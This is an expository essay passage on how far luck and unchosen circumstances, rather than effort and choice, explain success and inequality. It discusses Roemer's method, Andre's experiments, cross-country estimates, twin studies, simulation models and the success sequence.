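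Agule sets out three explanations for this effect. The first is that the abuse damaged the abilities that responsibility requires. A psychiatrist testified that Harris had antisocial personality disorder, probably because of how his family had treated him, and later doctors offered evidence of brain damage. The second draws on Fischer and Ravizza, who think people become responsible through an ordinary moral education, which Harris never had. The third, from Pereboom, is that Harris's history, rather than Harris himself, was the ultimate source of his crimes. Pereboom thinks the same is true of everyone, and that we notice it in this case because the history is so terrible.

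The first two explanations show why only some unchosen backgrounds excuse people. Farid's ordinary parents and poor school left him able to weigh reasons, so he has no excuse of this kind. Pereboom's explanation excuses Farid too, but it does not treat bad childhoods as special.

Agule is not satisfied with any of these views. If one of them were right, it would give a single answer to how responsible Harris was, even if that answer was hard to find, and once we had it, nothing should still trouble us. But people go on feeling torn. Agule thinks this is because Harris deserves both blame and sympathy, and the two reactions push us to treat him in conflicting ways. Governor Pete Wilson refused to spare Harris from execution but still expressed compassion for "Robert Harris the child".

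The case also shows that two people who are said to share a background may have little in common. Harris's father abused all his children, but when his mother left, she took the others and left Robert behind. The more exactly we describe what happened to someone, the fewer people have been through it, and the less we can learn from how others turned out.

Agule's proposal seems right about Harris. People can similarly admire Isla's work while thinking that Farid's school failed him. But this does not settle what they should earn. A theory of justice has to specify how much of her advantage Isla may keep.

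### When talent changes effort

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines this problem with an example of four people who share a fixed total of 80. It initially assumes that talent is entirely a matter of luck and that effort involves no luck.

| | Effort | Talent | Actual reward | Reward when only effort counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Low | Low | 10 | 17.5 |
| Dorothy | Low | High | 20 | 17.5 |
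| Claude | High | Low | 20 | 22.5 |
| Beatrice | High | High | 30 | 22.5 |

Adam and Dorothy made the same effort, so they should get the same, although she is talented and he is not. Beatrice and Claude should also get the same as each other, and more than the other two. The rewards in the last column meet these conditions, but so would others. If Adam and Dorothy got 15 each and the others 25, effort would earn an extra 10, as it does in the actual rewards, instead of the extra 5 in the last column. Ignoring talent therefore doesn't settle how much to reward hard work, so we again need a principle of stakes.

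Suppose that talent affects effort, perhaps because people practise more when practice brings better results. Adam would have worked hard if he had been talented, and Beatrice would have worked little if she had not been. Claude would work hard with or without talent, and Dorothy would not work hard in either case. The next table shows three ways to divide the 80. For the second, the encyclopedia gives only the order in which people should come, so the figures assume that effort is rewarded on the same scale as before.

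| | Actual effort | Effort with the other level of talent | Paid for actual effort | Paid for average effort | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Low | High | 17.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Beatrice | High | Low | 22.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude | High | High | 22.5 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Dorothy | Low | Low | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20 |

If we pay for actual effort, Adam can complain that he and Beatrice are the same sort of person, since each would work hard if talented and not otherwise. She gets 5 more only because she has the talent, which was not supposed to affect pay.

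If we pay for average effort, Adam and Beatrice get the same. But Beatrice can complain that she worked as hard as Claude and gets less because of what she would have done in other circumstances. Adam gets more than Dorothy, although neither worked hard. This resembles Zimmerman's view that a woman called in to work deserves the same blame as the drunk drivers because she would have joined them. Paying for average effort also requires officials to know what people would have done, and Hurley doubted that there is always a fact about that.

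According to the encyclopedia, there is another problem. On many accounts, responsibility depends on how someone actually came to act, as in the case of Farid, who chose to leave without knowing that his uncle would have had him expelled. To look beyond what Beatrice did to what made her do it, we seem to need the regression principle. On that principle nobody is responsible for anything, so the only division free of luck is 20 each. Claude, who would work hard whatever his talent, then gets the same as Dorothy, who never would.

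A compatibilist will probably prefer to reward actual effort, since Beatrice did do the work. But Adam still has a partial case. If his skills were in little demand, it may have been sensible for him not to try very hard, just as it was sensible for Farid to leave a school where half the pupils like him failed. Barry's point that people can be responsible for their choices and still have unequal options applies to both Adam and Farid.

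### Roemer's method

The economist John Roemer proposed a way to correct for such differences without finding out what each person would have done. He holds that people who are not responsible for their circumstances are also not responsible for the poor choices those circumstances lead them to make (Andre, 2023, *Shallow Meritocracy*).

Roemer's method starts with a list of circumstances for which people should not be held responsible, such as their parents' education, and groups together people who share the same circumstances. Roemer then ranks the members of each group by how much effort they made. He compares people's effort only within their group because how hard a group's members typically try is a fact about the group, and nobody chose which group to be born into. Opportunities are equal when people at the same rank in different groups end up equally well off.

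Suppose school is the only circumstance on the list, and five pupils at each school differ in how many hours a week they study at home. The table shows their hours, their later incomes, and what they would receive if the government could move money between them without losing any.

| Rank of effort | Farid's school | Isla's school | Each after equalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 0 hours, £14,000 | 4 hours, £22,000 | £18,000 |
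| 2 | 2 hours, £16,000 | 8 hours, £28,000 | £22,000 |
| 3 | 4 hours, £18,000 | 10 hours, £32,000 | £25,000 |
| 4 | 6 hours, £22,000 | 12 hours, £36,000 | £29,000 |
| 5 (most) | 10 hours, £30,000 | 16 hours, £42,000 | £36,000 |

Before the transfer, pupils at Farid's school average £20,000 and those at Isla's average £32,000. Afterwards, both average £26,000. The transfer leaves large differences within each school, from £18,000 to £36,000, because Roemer attributes them to effort.

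One pupil at each school studied for ten hours. At Farid's school ten hours was the most anyone did, and the transfer raises that pupil's income from £30,000 to £36,000. At Isla's school ten hours was only average, and the transfer cuts her schoolmate's income from £32,000 to £25,000. Roemer reasons that studying for ten hours takes unusual determination where most pupils barely study, but not where that is average.

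Because taxes change how much people work, strict equality could leave everybody poorer. In his 1998 book *Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer therefore uses a rule closer to Rawls's difference principle. He identifies which group is worse off at each rank, and favours the policy that does most for these people on average across the ranks.

Isla's schoolmate could object that she gave up as many evenings as the pupil at Farid's school but now has £11,000 less. Her work was just as tiring even if she studied only because her parents and friends expected it. Andre lists related reasons for rewarding the effort people actually make. People may behave worse if they do not have to answer fully for their choices, and someone who did little work has already enjoyed the time he saved.

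The method also corrects only for the average effect of a background. If the four people in the encyclopedia's example are sorted into two groups by talent, Claude ranks above Adam among the untalented, and Beatrice ranks above Dorothy among the talented. Roemer's method therefore puts Claude level with Beatrice and Adam level with Dorothy, which is the same as paying for actual effort. Adam can still complain that with more talent he would have been at the top of the other group. Rank is a good guide to what people would have done only if they would have kept the same rank in another group.

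The results also depend heavily on which circumstances are on the list. If the list contains only parents' income, a timid child of rich parents ranks low in her group, and the method treats her timidity as lack of effort. If it also contains temperament, intelligence and everything else people did not choose, each group has only one member. Ranks then mean nothing, and opportunities are equal only if everyone has the same outcome. Roemer leaves the list to each society, so people can use his method without first agreeing about free will, but a society that tends to blame the poor for their poverty will probably choose a short list.

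Effort is hard to observe. Economists who use Roemer's method often know only people's incomes and circumstances, so they estimate a person's effort from her income rank among people with the same circumstances. By this measure, Ben, whose customers disappeared when the city closed his street, would count as someone who hardly tried.

### Whether people allow for unequal incentives

In experiments with about 9,000 Americans, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, Andre tested whether ordinary people make any such correction. Workers hired online could do as many tasks collecting email addresses as they liked, and a lottery set each worker's pay at either 50 cents or 10 cents a task. Workers who knew their rate averaged 16.8 tasks at 50 cents and 5 at 10 cents.

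In the main experiment, 653 spectators could each divide, as they saw fit, the joint earnings of two workers who were paid at different rates. They did this for eight combinations of effort. Seven were hypothetical, and the spectators did not know which one was real. Andre carried out the decisions of 100 randomly chosen spectators, so a spectator's answers could cost a worker money.

Half the spectators heard that both workers had learned their pay rate only after they finished. These workers had chosen how much to work under identical conditions, so a difference in effort reflected a difference in willingness to work. The other spectators heard that the workers had known their rate from the start, so the low rate had also discouraged one of them. Spectators who wanted to allow for this should have given him a larger share for the same amount of work.

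Spectators made up for much of the difference in pay, but not for its effect on how hard the low-paid worker tried. Without any redistribution he would have received 31.9 per cent of the money on average. Spectators gave him 44.1 per cent when he had not known his rate and 43.6 per cent when he had. The experiment was large enough to rule out that knowing his rate raised his share by more than 0.8 percentage points. Two further versions gave much the same result, and an estimate from all three, with 2,409 spectators, put the increase at zero.

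Ignorance does not explain this, since spectators thought that workers did 3.46 times as many tasks at the high rate, slightly above the true figure of 3.33. In another version, Andre told spectators how strong the effect was and showed them comments from discouraged workers, and they still gave the worker on the low rate only 43.5 per cent. This matters for Roemer because his method uses this kind of information about the average effect of a circumstance on a group.

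Spectators did respond when they learned what the particular worker in front of them would have done. For this experiment, with 945 spectators, Andre had new workers commit in advance to a number of tasks at each rate. In one of the cases, the better-paid worker did 35 tasks and the other did 15, but would have done 35 at the higher rate. Together they earned $19. Most spectators gave the worse-paid worker one of three amounts, or something close to it:

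- $1.50, or 8 per cent, which is what he earned at his own rate
- $5.70, or 30 per cent, which matches his share of the tasks
- $9.50, or 50 per cent, which matches what he would have done

Across the cases Andre compared, proof that the worker would have matched his partner raised the worker's share by 9.7 percentage points, nearly doubling it.

From a wider range of cases, Andre estimates that 40 per cent of Americans want to reward the effort people actually make, even when they know that unequal pay caused the difference. Another 28 per cent would reward the effort people would have made under equal conditions. About 16 per cent accept whatever the workers earned, and 15 per cent always divide the money equally. More spectators wanted to allow for the effect of unequal pay on one worker when the other had selfishly taken the higher rate for himself.

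The 40 per cent may have good reasons, and an experiment can't show that they are wrong. The spectators who would allow for unequal conditions only with proof are harder to defend. Workers outside a laboratory can almost never prove what they would have done, so Andre says they face a "burden of the doubt". Farid is in the same position. If 50 of every 60 leavers from his school would have stayed at a better one, it is probably a mistake to treat him as one of the other 10 because he lacks proof. It would be more reasonable to give him most of the allowance he would get with proof.

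The same pattern appeared in stories closer to ordinary life, though the money was imaginary. In one, a white employee works hard for a promotion and gets a $10,000 bonus. His black colleague does not try, because their boss is racist and has never promoted anyone who was not white. Only 42 per cent of participants gave the black employee any of the bonus, and his average share was 14 per cent. When the story added that he would have worked just as hard with a fair boss, his share rose by 13.6 points. In another story, a man from a poor family, who had always heard that the poor stay poor, never works hard and earns $25,000 a year. A man from a rich family works hard and earns $125,000. Participants gave the first man 24 per cent of the total, up from the 17 per cent he earned. Adding that he would have worked just as hard in better circumstances raised his share by only 4 points.

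In a separate survey, 81 per cent of those who judged the promotion story called the employees' unequal circumstances unfair, yet 96 per cent thought it fair that the employees' different choices led to different outcomes. Andre expects people with such views to accept measures that make circumstances more equal before people choose, but to resist redistribution afterwards, because it overrides the reward for a choice already made. They might pay for more teachers at Farid's school while he was still deciding whether to stay, but object to raising his income at forty.

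## How much of success comes from things people did not choose

Andre's participants objected to unequal circumstances but accepted the results of different choices, so how much they would want to change depends on how much inequality comes from circumstances. Most economists who try to measure this group people who share a background, as Roemer proposed. Other researchers compare siblings and twins, follow children whose families move house, or simulate careers. The estimates range from about 5 per cent to more than 75 per cent, partly because countries differ and partly because the studies measure different things.

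### What a share of inequality measures

Among the ten pupils in the earlier example, the five at Farid's school earned an average of £20,000 before any transfer, and the five at Isla's earned £32,000. To find how much of the inequality among all ten is associated with their schools, an economist replaces each pupil's income with their school's average and measures the inequality that remains.

One way to measure inequality is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. With incomes in thousands of pounds, the variance is 75.2 for the ten real incomes and 36 for the school averages, so the school "explains" about 48% of the inequality.

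36 ÷ 75.2 = 0.48,

or 48 per cent of the variance. The word means only that knowing a pupil's school helps to predict the pupil's income.

Economists who study opportunity more often use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.189 for the actual incomes and 0.115 for the school averages, so by this measure the school's share is 61 per cent. Making the schools equal would reduce inequality by less than that. If we scaled the incomes so that both schools averaged £26,000, the Gini coefficient would fall by only about a quarter, to 0.140. A third measure, the mean log deviation, divides exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them, and by this measure the school's share is 47 per cent.

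All these figures describe one population. If every pupil went to a school like Isla's, schools would explain none of the differences in income, though good teaching would matter as much as before. We also can't learn much from the figures about any one person. The best-paid pupil from Farid's school earns more than two of the five from Isla's, and it would be a mistake to say that Isla owes 48 per cent of her income to her school.

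The estimates also leave out any circumstance that a survey did not record, such as the parents' wealth or a childhood illness. Economists therefore usually treat them as lower bounds, unless the researchers sorted people into so many small groups that chance differences look like effects of background.

The other 52 per cent includes how hard people worked, but also errors in the data and events like the closure of Ben's street, so not all of it is choice. If a pupil studies hard because an aunt encouraged her, and the surveys didn't cover this, the method treats the studying as the pupil's own effort.

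### Estimates across countries

The widest set of estimates comes from *Global Estimates of Opportunity and Mobility* (Ferreira, Peragine and colleagues, 2026), which uses 196 household surveys from 72 countries that are home to two-thirds of the world's people. The surveys recorded each adult's household income, or household spending in some poorer countries, and at least five of seven circumstances: sex, ethnicity, place of birth, and each parent's education and occupation.

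These circumstances combine into thousands of possible groups, many of them tiny, so the researchers use an algorithm to choose the groups. It splits the sample in two by the circumstance most clearly connected with income, such as the father's education, then keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way. For their preferred estimates, the researchers average the predictions of 200 of these "trees", each built from a different random part of the sample. They then compare inequality in predicted incomes with inequality in actual incomes.

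On average, circumstances account for 40.9 per cent of inequality as measured by the Gini coefficient. The table gives the latest figures for some of the countries.

| Country and survey year | Share by Gini coefficient | Share by mean log deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2019 | 26.9% | 5.6% |
| United Kingdom, 2011 | 29.5% | 7.9% |
| Sweden, 2019 | 34.0% | 10.0% |
| United States, 2014 | 41.6% | 15.2% |
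| Spain, 2019 | 44.2% | 16.8% |
| India, 2012 | 53.0% | 23.7% |
| Brazil, 2014 | 65.7% | 38.1% |
| South Africa, 2017 | 76.7% | 52.1% |

Both columns rank these countries in the same order, but the share of American inequality associated with background is two-fifths in the first and about a seventh in the second. Both figures are correct, but the ranking seems more informative than either number. Countries with more inequality also tend to have a larger share of it associated with background, and Ferreira and colleagues think that each increases the other, because gaps between parents become gaps in their children's opportunities.

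Parents' education or occupation is the most important circumstance in most of the countries, but ethnicity matters most in South Africa and place of birth in China. These results are descriptive and don't show what would happen if someone's father had stayed longer at school. The method also assumes that people in a household share its income equally, so it misses much of the effect of being born female.

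Estimates for Spain depend heavily on method. Surveys record people's incomes at different ages, and a 28-year-old with a low income may have a high one later. Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas (2026), in *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning*, corrected for this with a separate age profile for each background group, using a 2023 survey. They found that circumstances account for about 9 per cent of Spanish income inequality, measured by the mean log deviation. The age correction lowered the share by only about one percentage point, so most of the gap between their figure and the 16.8 per cent in the table must come from other differences in data and method.

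Studies with better records tend to attribute more of income inequality to circumstances people did not choose. Adermon, Brandén and Nybom (2025), in *The Relationship Between Intergenerational Mobility and Equality of Opportunity*, followed about 1.08 million people born in Sweden between 1965 and 1980. They averaged each person's income between the ages of 30 and 40 and counted circumstances such as parents' income, family size, parents' divorce and a parent's early death. These circumstances accounted for 39 per cent of income inequality in the whole country, measured by the Gini coefficient. When they analysed 126 local labour markets separately, the average share was 24 per cent, probably because comparisons within a region leave out the differences between regions.

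The same records give a much smaller number if we look only at fathers' incomes. A child whose father stood ten places higher in the income ranking stood about two and a half places higher on average. Squaring that ratio, 0.25, gives the share of variance in children's rankings associated with fathers' rankings, about 6 per cent. A father's income is only one of the things that families pass on, so this small share doesn't show that family matters little.

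### Country of birth

National estimates compare Ana only with people in her own country, so they leave out her luck in being born there. The economist Branko Milanovic measured this in *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2015), using household surveys from 118 countries. He found that two facts about the country where a person lives, its average income and how unequal it is, accounted for more than half of the differences in income among the world's people.

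Some people choose their country by migrating, but only about 3 or 4 per cent of the world's people live outside the country they were born in, and rich countries turn away many who want to come. Milanovic's data are from around 2008, and fast growth in Asia has since narrowed some of the gaps between countries. Country of birth is still probably the strongest evidence that circumstances matter, because nobody has to guess at hidden traits to see that a baker with Ana's palate and habits would earn far less in Niger.

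### Siblings, twins and genes

Comparing siblings avoids the need to list circumstances. If brothers and sisters have similar incomes, something they share must be responsible, whether or not a survey recorded it. The sibling correlation is the share of the variance in (the logarithm of) income that siblings have in common. Adermon and colleagues estimate it at 0.27 for Sweden. This isn't directly comparable with their figure of 39 per cent, which uses the Gini coefficient.

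One national figure can also hide differences between groups. *Do sibling correlations in skills, schooling, and earnings vary by socioeconomic background?* (2025) uses Swedish registers and finds that siblings generally resemble each other less in these outcomes the higher their parents' status. Growing up in a poor family seems to make siblings' outcomes more alike.

Siblings also differ in ways they did not choose, as in Robert Harris's family. In a Canadian study, *Intergenerational transmission of inequalities*, children with a low birth weight were 4 per cent less likely than their brothers and sisters to rise above their parents' place in the income ranking. Siblings share only about half of the genes that vary between people, and the sibling correlation leaves out the effects of the rest.

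Twin studies try to separate genes from home. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins about half of them, like other siblings. Suppose that the correlation in years of schooling is 0.74 between identical twins and 0.525 between fraternal twins. If both kinds of twins have equally similar homes, the extra resemblance of 0.215 comes from the extra half of the genes, so the genetic share is

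2 × (0.74 − 0.525) = 0.43.

The part due to the home that twins share is then 0.74 − 0.43 = 0.31, and the remaining 0.26 comes from whatever makes identical twins differ. Silventoinen and colleagues (2020) found the same shares, 43 per cent for genes and 31 per cent for the shared home, in pooled data on the education of 193,518 twins from 16 countries. Using twenty years of records on Finnish twins, Hyytinen and colleagues (2019) attributed to genes about 40 per cent of the differences in women's lifetime earnings and slightly more than half of those in men's. They attributed almost none to the shared home.

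If these figures are right, genes and home together account for about three-quarters of the differences in schooling. But parents and teachers may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would inflate the genetic share. A genetic effect can also depend on how a society treats people. If schools turned away children with red hair, genes for red hair would "explain" part of the differences in schooling.

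Studies that measure DNA directly give much smaller estimates of genetic influence than twin studies do. Kweon and colleagues (2025) searched the genomes of 668,288 people of European descent for variants associated with income. An index based on these variants predicted between 1 and 5 per cent of the differences in income, and only about a quarter of that was a direct effect of a person's own genes. The rest mostly reflects things associated with the genes, such as the homes that parents with the same variants provide. For education, Okbay and colleagues (2022) studied about 3 million people, and their index predicted 12 to 16 per cent of the differences. About half of the index's association with education was direct. Present methods miss rare variants, so these figures don't refute the twin studies, but nobody could tell from Ana's DNA that she would do well.

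Genes also make it harder to separate circumstance from choice. If Dora inherited some of her stubbornness, her genes helped produce her decision to set two alarms. Skeptics and compatibilists will disagree about whether that makes the decision a matter of luck, and heritability estimates cannot settle the disagreement.

### Moving to a better area

Children don't choose where they grow up. To test whether the place itself affects their success, the economists Raj Chetty and Nathaniel Hendren (2018) used American tax records on more than seven million families that moved, and compared children who moved to the same area at different ages. If the area only attracted families whose children would have done well anyway, a child's age on arrival should make no difference.

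Chetty and Hendren found that for each year a child spent in a new area after moving, her adult income came about 4 per cent closer to that of children who had always lived there. They found the same pattern when they compared siblings, so a younger sister gained more from a good move than her older brother did. They also estimated that growing up from birth in a county one standard deviation better than average raises the income of a child from a poor family by about 10 per cent.

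Families might still choose to move at moments that suit the younger child, but a randomised experiment gave similar results. In the 1990s the US government held lotteries among about 4,600 families in public housing and gave some of the winners vouchers they could use only in low-poverty areas. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) found that children under 13 whose families used these vouchers earned 31 per cent more in their mid-twenties than similar children who had no voucher. Older children gained nothing and may have lost a little, perhaps because moving disrupted their lives.

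These studies are more useful than the shares because they estimate how changing a child's circumstances affects her income. They are also strong evidence that the differences between areas are not just differences between the people in them.

### The Talent vs Luck model

None of this measures luck after childhood. In *Talent vs Luck*, Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018) tried to isolate it with a computer model that received a great deal of attention. The model has 1,000 simulated people, or agents, each with a fixed talent level between 0 and 1. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so about two-thirds of agents have a talent between 0.5 and 0.7. All start with 10 units of capital.

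The agents stand still on a square map while 500 dots, half of them lucky and half unlucky, move at random. The simulation runs for 80 steps of six months each, or 40 years. When an unlucky dot comes close to an agent, her capital halves. When a lucky dot does, her capital doubles with a probability equal to her talent, so an agent with a talent of 0.6 benefits from about six in ten lucky events.

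In a typical run of the simulation, the 20 richest agents ended with 44 per cent of the capital, and almost half of the agents had less than they began with. The richest agent had 2,560 units and a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented agent, at 0.89, finished with 0.625 units. Over 100 runs, the largest fortune, 40,960 units, went to an agent with average talent. Pluchino and colleagues conclude that luck matters more than talent in reaching very high levels of success.

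Much of this follows from the model's rules. Capital doubles or halves, so a few events make a large difference. Eight more doublings than halvings turn 10 units into 2,560. Luck compounds here, whereas Dennett expected it to average out. Talent can only raise the chance of using a lucky event. An agent with a talent of 0.7 who meets five lucky events can expect 3.5 doublings, against 3 for an agent with a talent of 0.6, which makes her about 1.4 times as rich. Using one more lucky event would double her capital. Agents met fewer than two lucky events on average, so talent had few chances to make a difference. Challet, Pluchino and Biondo (2019), in *On the origins of extreme wealth inequality*, removed the unlucky events and still got the same very large inequality.

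Pluchino and colleagues argue that luck must affect wealth in the real world too, because talent follows a bell curve while wealth has a long tail of very rich people. But such a tail can arise without luck if each increase in talent multiplies income. If income doubled with every 0.1 of talent, someone with a talent of 0.9 would earn eight times as much as someone with 0.6.

Another major reason the richest agent is usually not very talented is that very talented agents are rare. In a population of 1,000, only about 23 agents have a talent above 0.8, while hundreds are near the average. Yet the curve that the researchers fitted to 10,000 winners implies that an agent with a talent of 0.8 is about three times as likely to finish first as an agent with 0.6. The researchers acknowledge that talent improves an agent's chances even though the typical winner is not exceptionally talented, but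 popular accounts easily miss this distinction.

Choice hardly appears in the model. Its "talent" includes determination and hard work, which never change, and agents can't move away from trouble or insure against it, as Ben could. In Scientific American's *The Role of Luck in Life Success*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman points out that real talent develops over time, and the researchers accepted the point. The model also understates luck in one respect, because every agent starts with the same capital.

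The researchers also used the model to compare ways of distributing grants. Without grants, 32 per cent of the agents with a talent above 0.7 finished with more than their original 10 units. Giving every agent 1 unit every five years raised that share to 69 per cent. Giving 5 units each time to the most successful quarter cost more and raised the share only to 41 per cent. This illustrates how rewarding past success can reward past luck. But the test favours equal grants, because the eight payments of 1 unit lift anyone who meets no events from 10 units to 18.

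Skill has more effect on success when it matters at every step. Furtado (2020), in *Contributions of Talent, Perspective, Context and Luck to Success*, simulated 100,000 games of the board game Risk, in which six players drew one of three strategies at random and rolled dice to fight battles. If strategy made no difference, each strategy would have won a third of the games, but the best one won 52.6 per cent. A player who used it would win about 26 per cent of games, compared with 17 per cent if all six players were equal, so luck still mattered a great deal.

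### When a little luck decides who wins

Chance can also decide who wins even when it has little effect on how well anyone performs. In *Success and Luck* (2016), the economist Robert Frank simulated contests among 100,000 people, each with random scores from 0 to 100 for ability, effort and luck. Ability and effort each counted for 49 per cent of the total score and luck for 2 per cent. The winners had an average luck score of about 90, and in 78 per cent of the contests someone else had a higher combined score for ability and effort than the winner.

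This happens because, with 100,000 contestants, about 80 will be within two points of a perfect score for ability and effort together. Luck is worth up to two points, so it can easily decide among them. But a contestant with poor scores can't win. By the same arithmetic, winners average more than 99 out of 100 for both ability and effort. Frank's winners are therefore very different from those of the Talent vs Luck model, though people often cite the two together.

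Sobkowicz, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions*, then built a model with elimination rounds. A million agents compete in groups of ten, and the best in each group goes through, so that after six rounds one is left. An agent's performance in each round is

a × talent + (1 − a) × luck,

where talent stays the same, luck is a new random number each time, and a is the weight of talent. With a weight of one half and a fairly wide spread of talent, nearly all the agents who reached the final had a talent above 0.8. Winners also had better than average luck in almost every round. The winner needs both, because each round removes more of the agents who have only one.

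The two models differ mainly in how luck affects results. In the tournament, luck can add only a limited amount to one performance, and it is drawn again in the next round. In the Talent vs Luck model, the gains from luck have no upper limit and carry over. Promotion within a large firm is probably closer to the tournament, and opening a bakery or buying shares closer to the Talent vs Luck model.

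Sobkowicz and colleagues fitted their model to the Olympic 100 metres, which has strict rules and little room for chance. The best fit gave luck a weight of 4 per cent for men and 6 per cent for women. The figure for women is probably too high, because it implies that a runner's times vary from race to race about twice as much as they really do. Even 4 per cent could matter a lot, since about 1 per cent separated the winner, Usain Bolt, from the runner who came fourth in the 2016 men's final.

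So the finalists deserve their reputation as great sprinters, if people deserve credit for talent and training, but the gap between their rewards is much harder to defend. Those who narrowly lost may have the strongest complaint. The model leaves out the children who never had a coach. As with Carla, who never got a loan, no one knows what they would have done.

### The same songs in nine groups

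We can't rerun Ana's life to see how often her bakery would do well, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) did something similar with songs. They set up a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the titles. Others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned this second group to eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

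The choices of people who saw no counts measured how good the songs were, or at least how much people liked them when choosing on their own. In the worlds with counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and it was harder to predict which songs would become popular. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th of 48 among people who chose on their own, but it came first in one world with counts and 40th in another.

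In the experiment, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for those in between. Pluchino and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite it as showing that a song's success had no correlation with its quality. The worlds differed only in which visitors arrived and in what order, so chance must account for the differences between them.

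The experiment applies most directly to products that people judge partly by how many others want them. A queue outside Ana's shop may attract customers who would not otherwise have tried her bread, so an early lucky week could matter for years. The experiment applies less to a plumber or a nurse, whose clients and employers mostly learn about the work from its results.

### The success sequence

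The best-known evidence for the role of choice concerns the "success sequence" of finishing at least secondary school, getting a full-time job, and marrying before having children, in that order. Ron Haskins and Isabel Sawhill popularised the idea in *Creating an Opportunity Society* (2009). Wendy Wang and Bradford Wilcox followed Americans born in the early 1980s in *The Millennial Success Sequence* (2017). Of those who had taken all three steps, 3 per cent were poor at the ages of 28 to 34, compared with more than half of those who had taken none.

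The sequence is also associated with success among people who grew up in poorer families. Among young adults from the poorest third of families, 71 per cent of those who had taken all the steps had reached the middle third of incomes or higher, compared with 41 per cent of those who had missed at least one. Supporters conclude that young people have a good deal of control over whether they end up poor, and that telling them otherwise does not help them. Background does not determine everything, since people from similar homes ended up with very different incomes.

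Critics answer that people who take the three steps already differ from those who don't. A pupil at a good school, in good health and with a stable family finds all three steps easier, and would probably have avoided poverty anyway. Isla's good school made staying an easy choice, so it would be odd to credit her later income entirely to that decision.

Another criticism, made by the writer Matt Bruenig, is that full-time work accounts for nearly all the low poverty among people who follow the sequence. This is close to arithmetic, since a full-time job at $10 an hour paid $20,800 a year in 2017, just above the official poverty line for a family of three. Steelworkers whose plant closes, or parents who can't find childcare, may want to work full time but be unable to.

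Some studies have tried to separate the effect of a single step, such as delaying motherhood, from the differences between people who take it and people who don't. Joseph Hotz, Susan McElroy and Seth Sanders (2005) compared American teenage mothers with teenagers who became pregnant but miscarried. Miscarriage is largely a matter of chance, so the second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first if they had waited. They found much less harm to the mothers' later schooling and earnings than ordinary comparisons suggest. Adam Ashcraft, Iván Fernández-Val and Kevin Lang (2013) adjusted for the way abortion makes the miscarriage group less typical, and found modest harm.

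The case that schooling itself raises earnings is stronger. Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger (1991) studied American pupils, who could leave school at a certain birthday, so those born early in the year could leave after less schooling. They found that the extra schooling the law required raised earnings by about as much as ordinary comparisons of people with more and less schooling would predict. Other economists have questioned how reliable birth dates are for this purpose, but studies of laws that raised the leaving age have also often found gains of varying size. If schooling does raise earnings, Farid lost something by leaving, even if his bad school made the loss smaller than Isla's would have been.

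Settling the dispute over selection would not settle the dispute over luck. Suppose that people who follow the sequence do well mainly because they are patient and reliable, and would have done well in any order. The steps would then matter less than supporters think, but the success would still come from what these people are like and how they act. Dennett would give them credit for that, while Strawson would question whether they are responsible for being patient in the first place.
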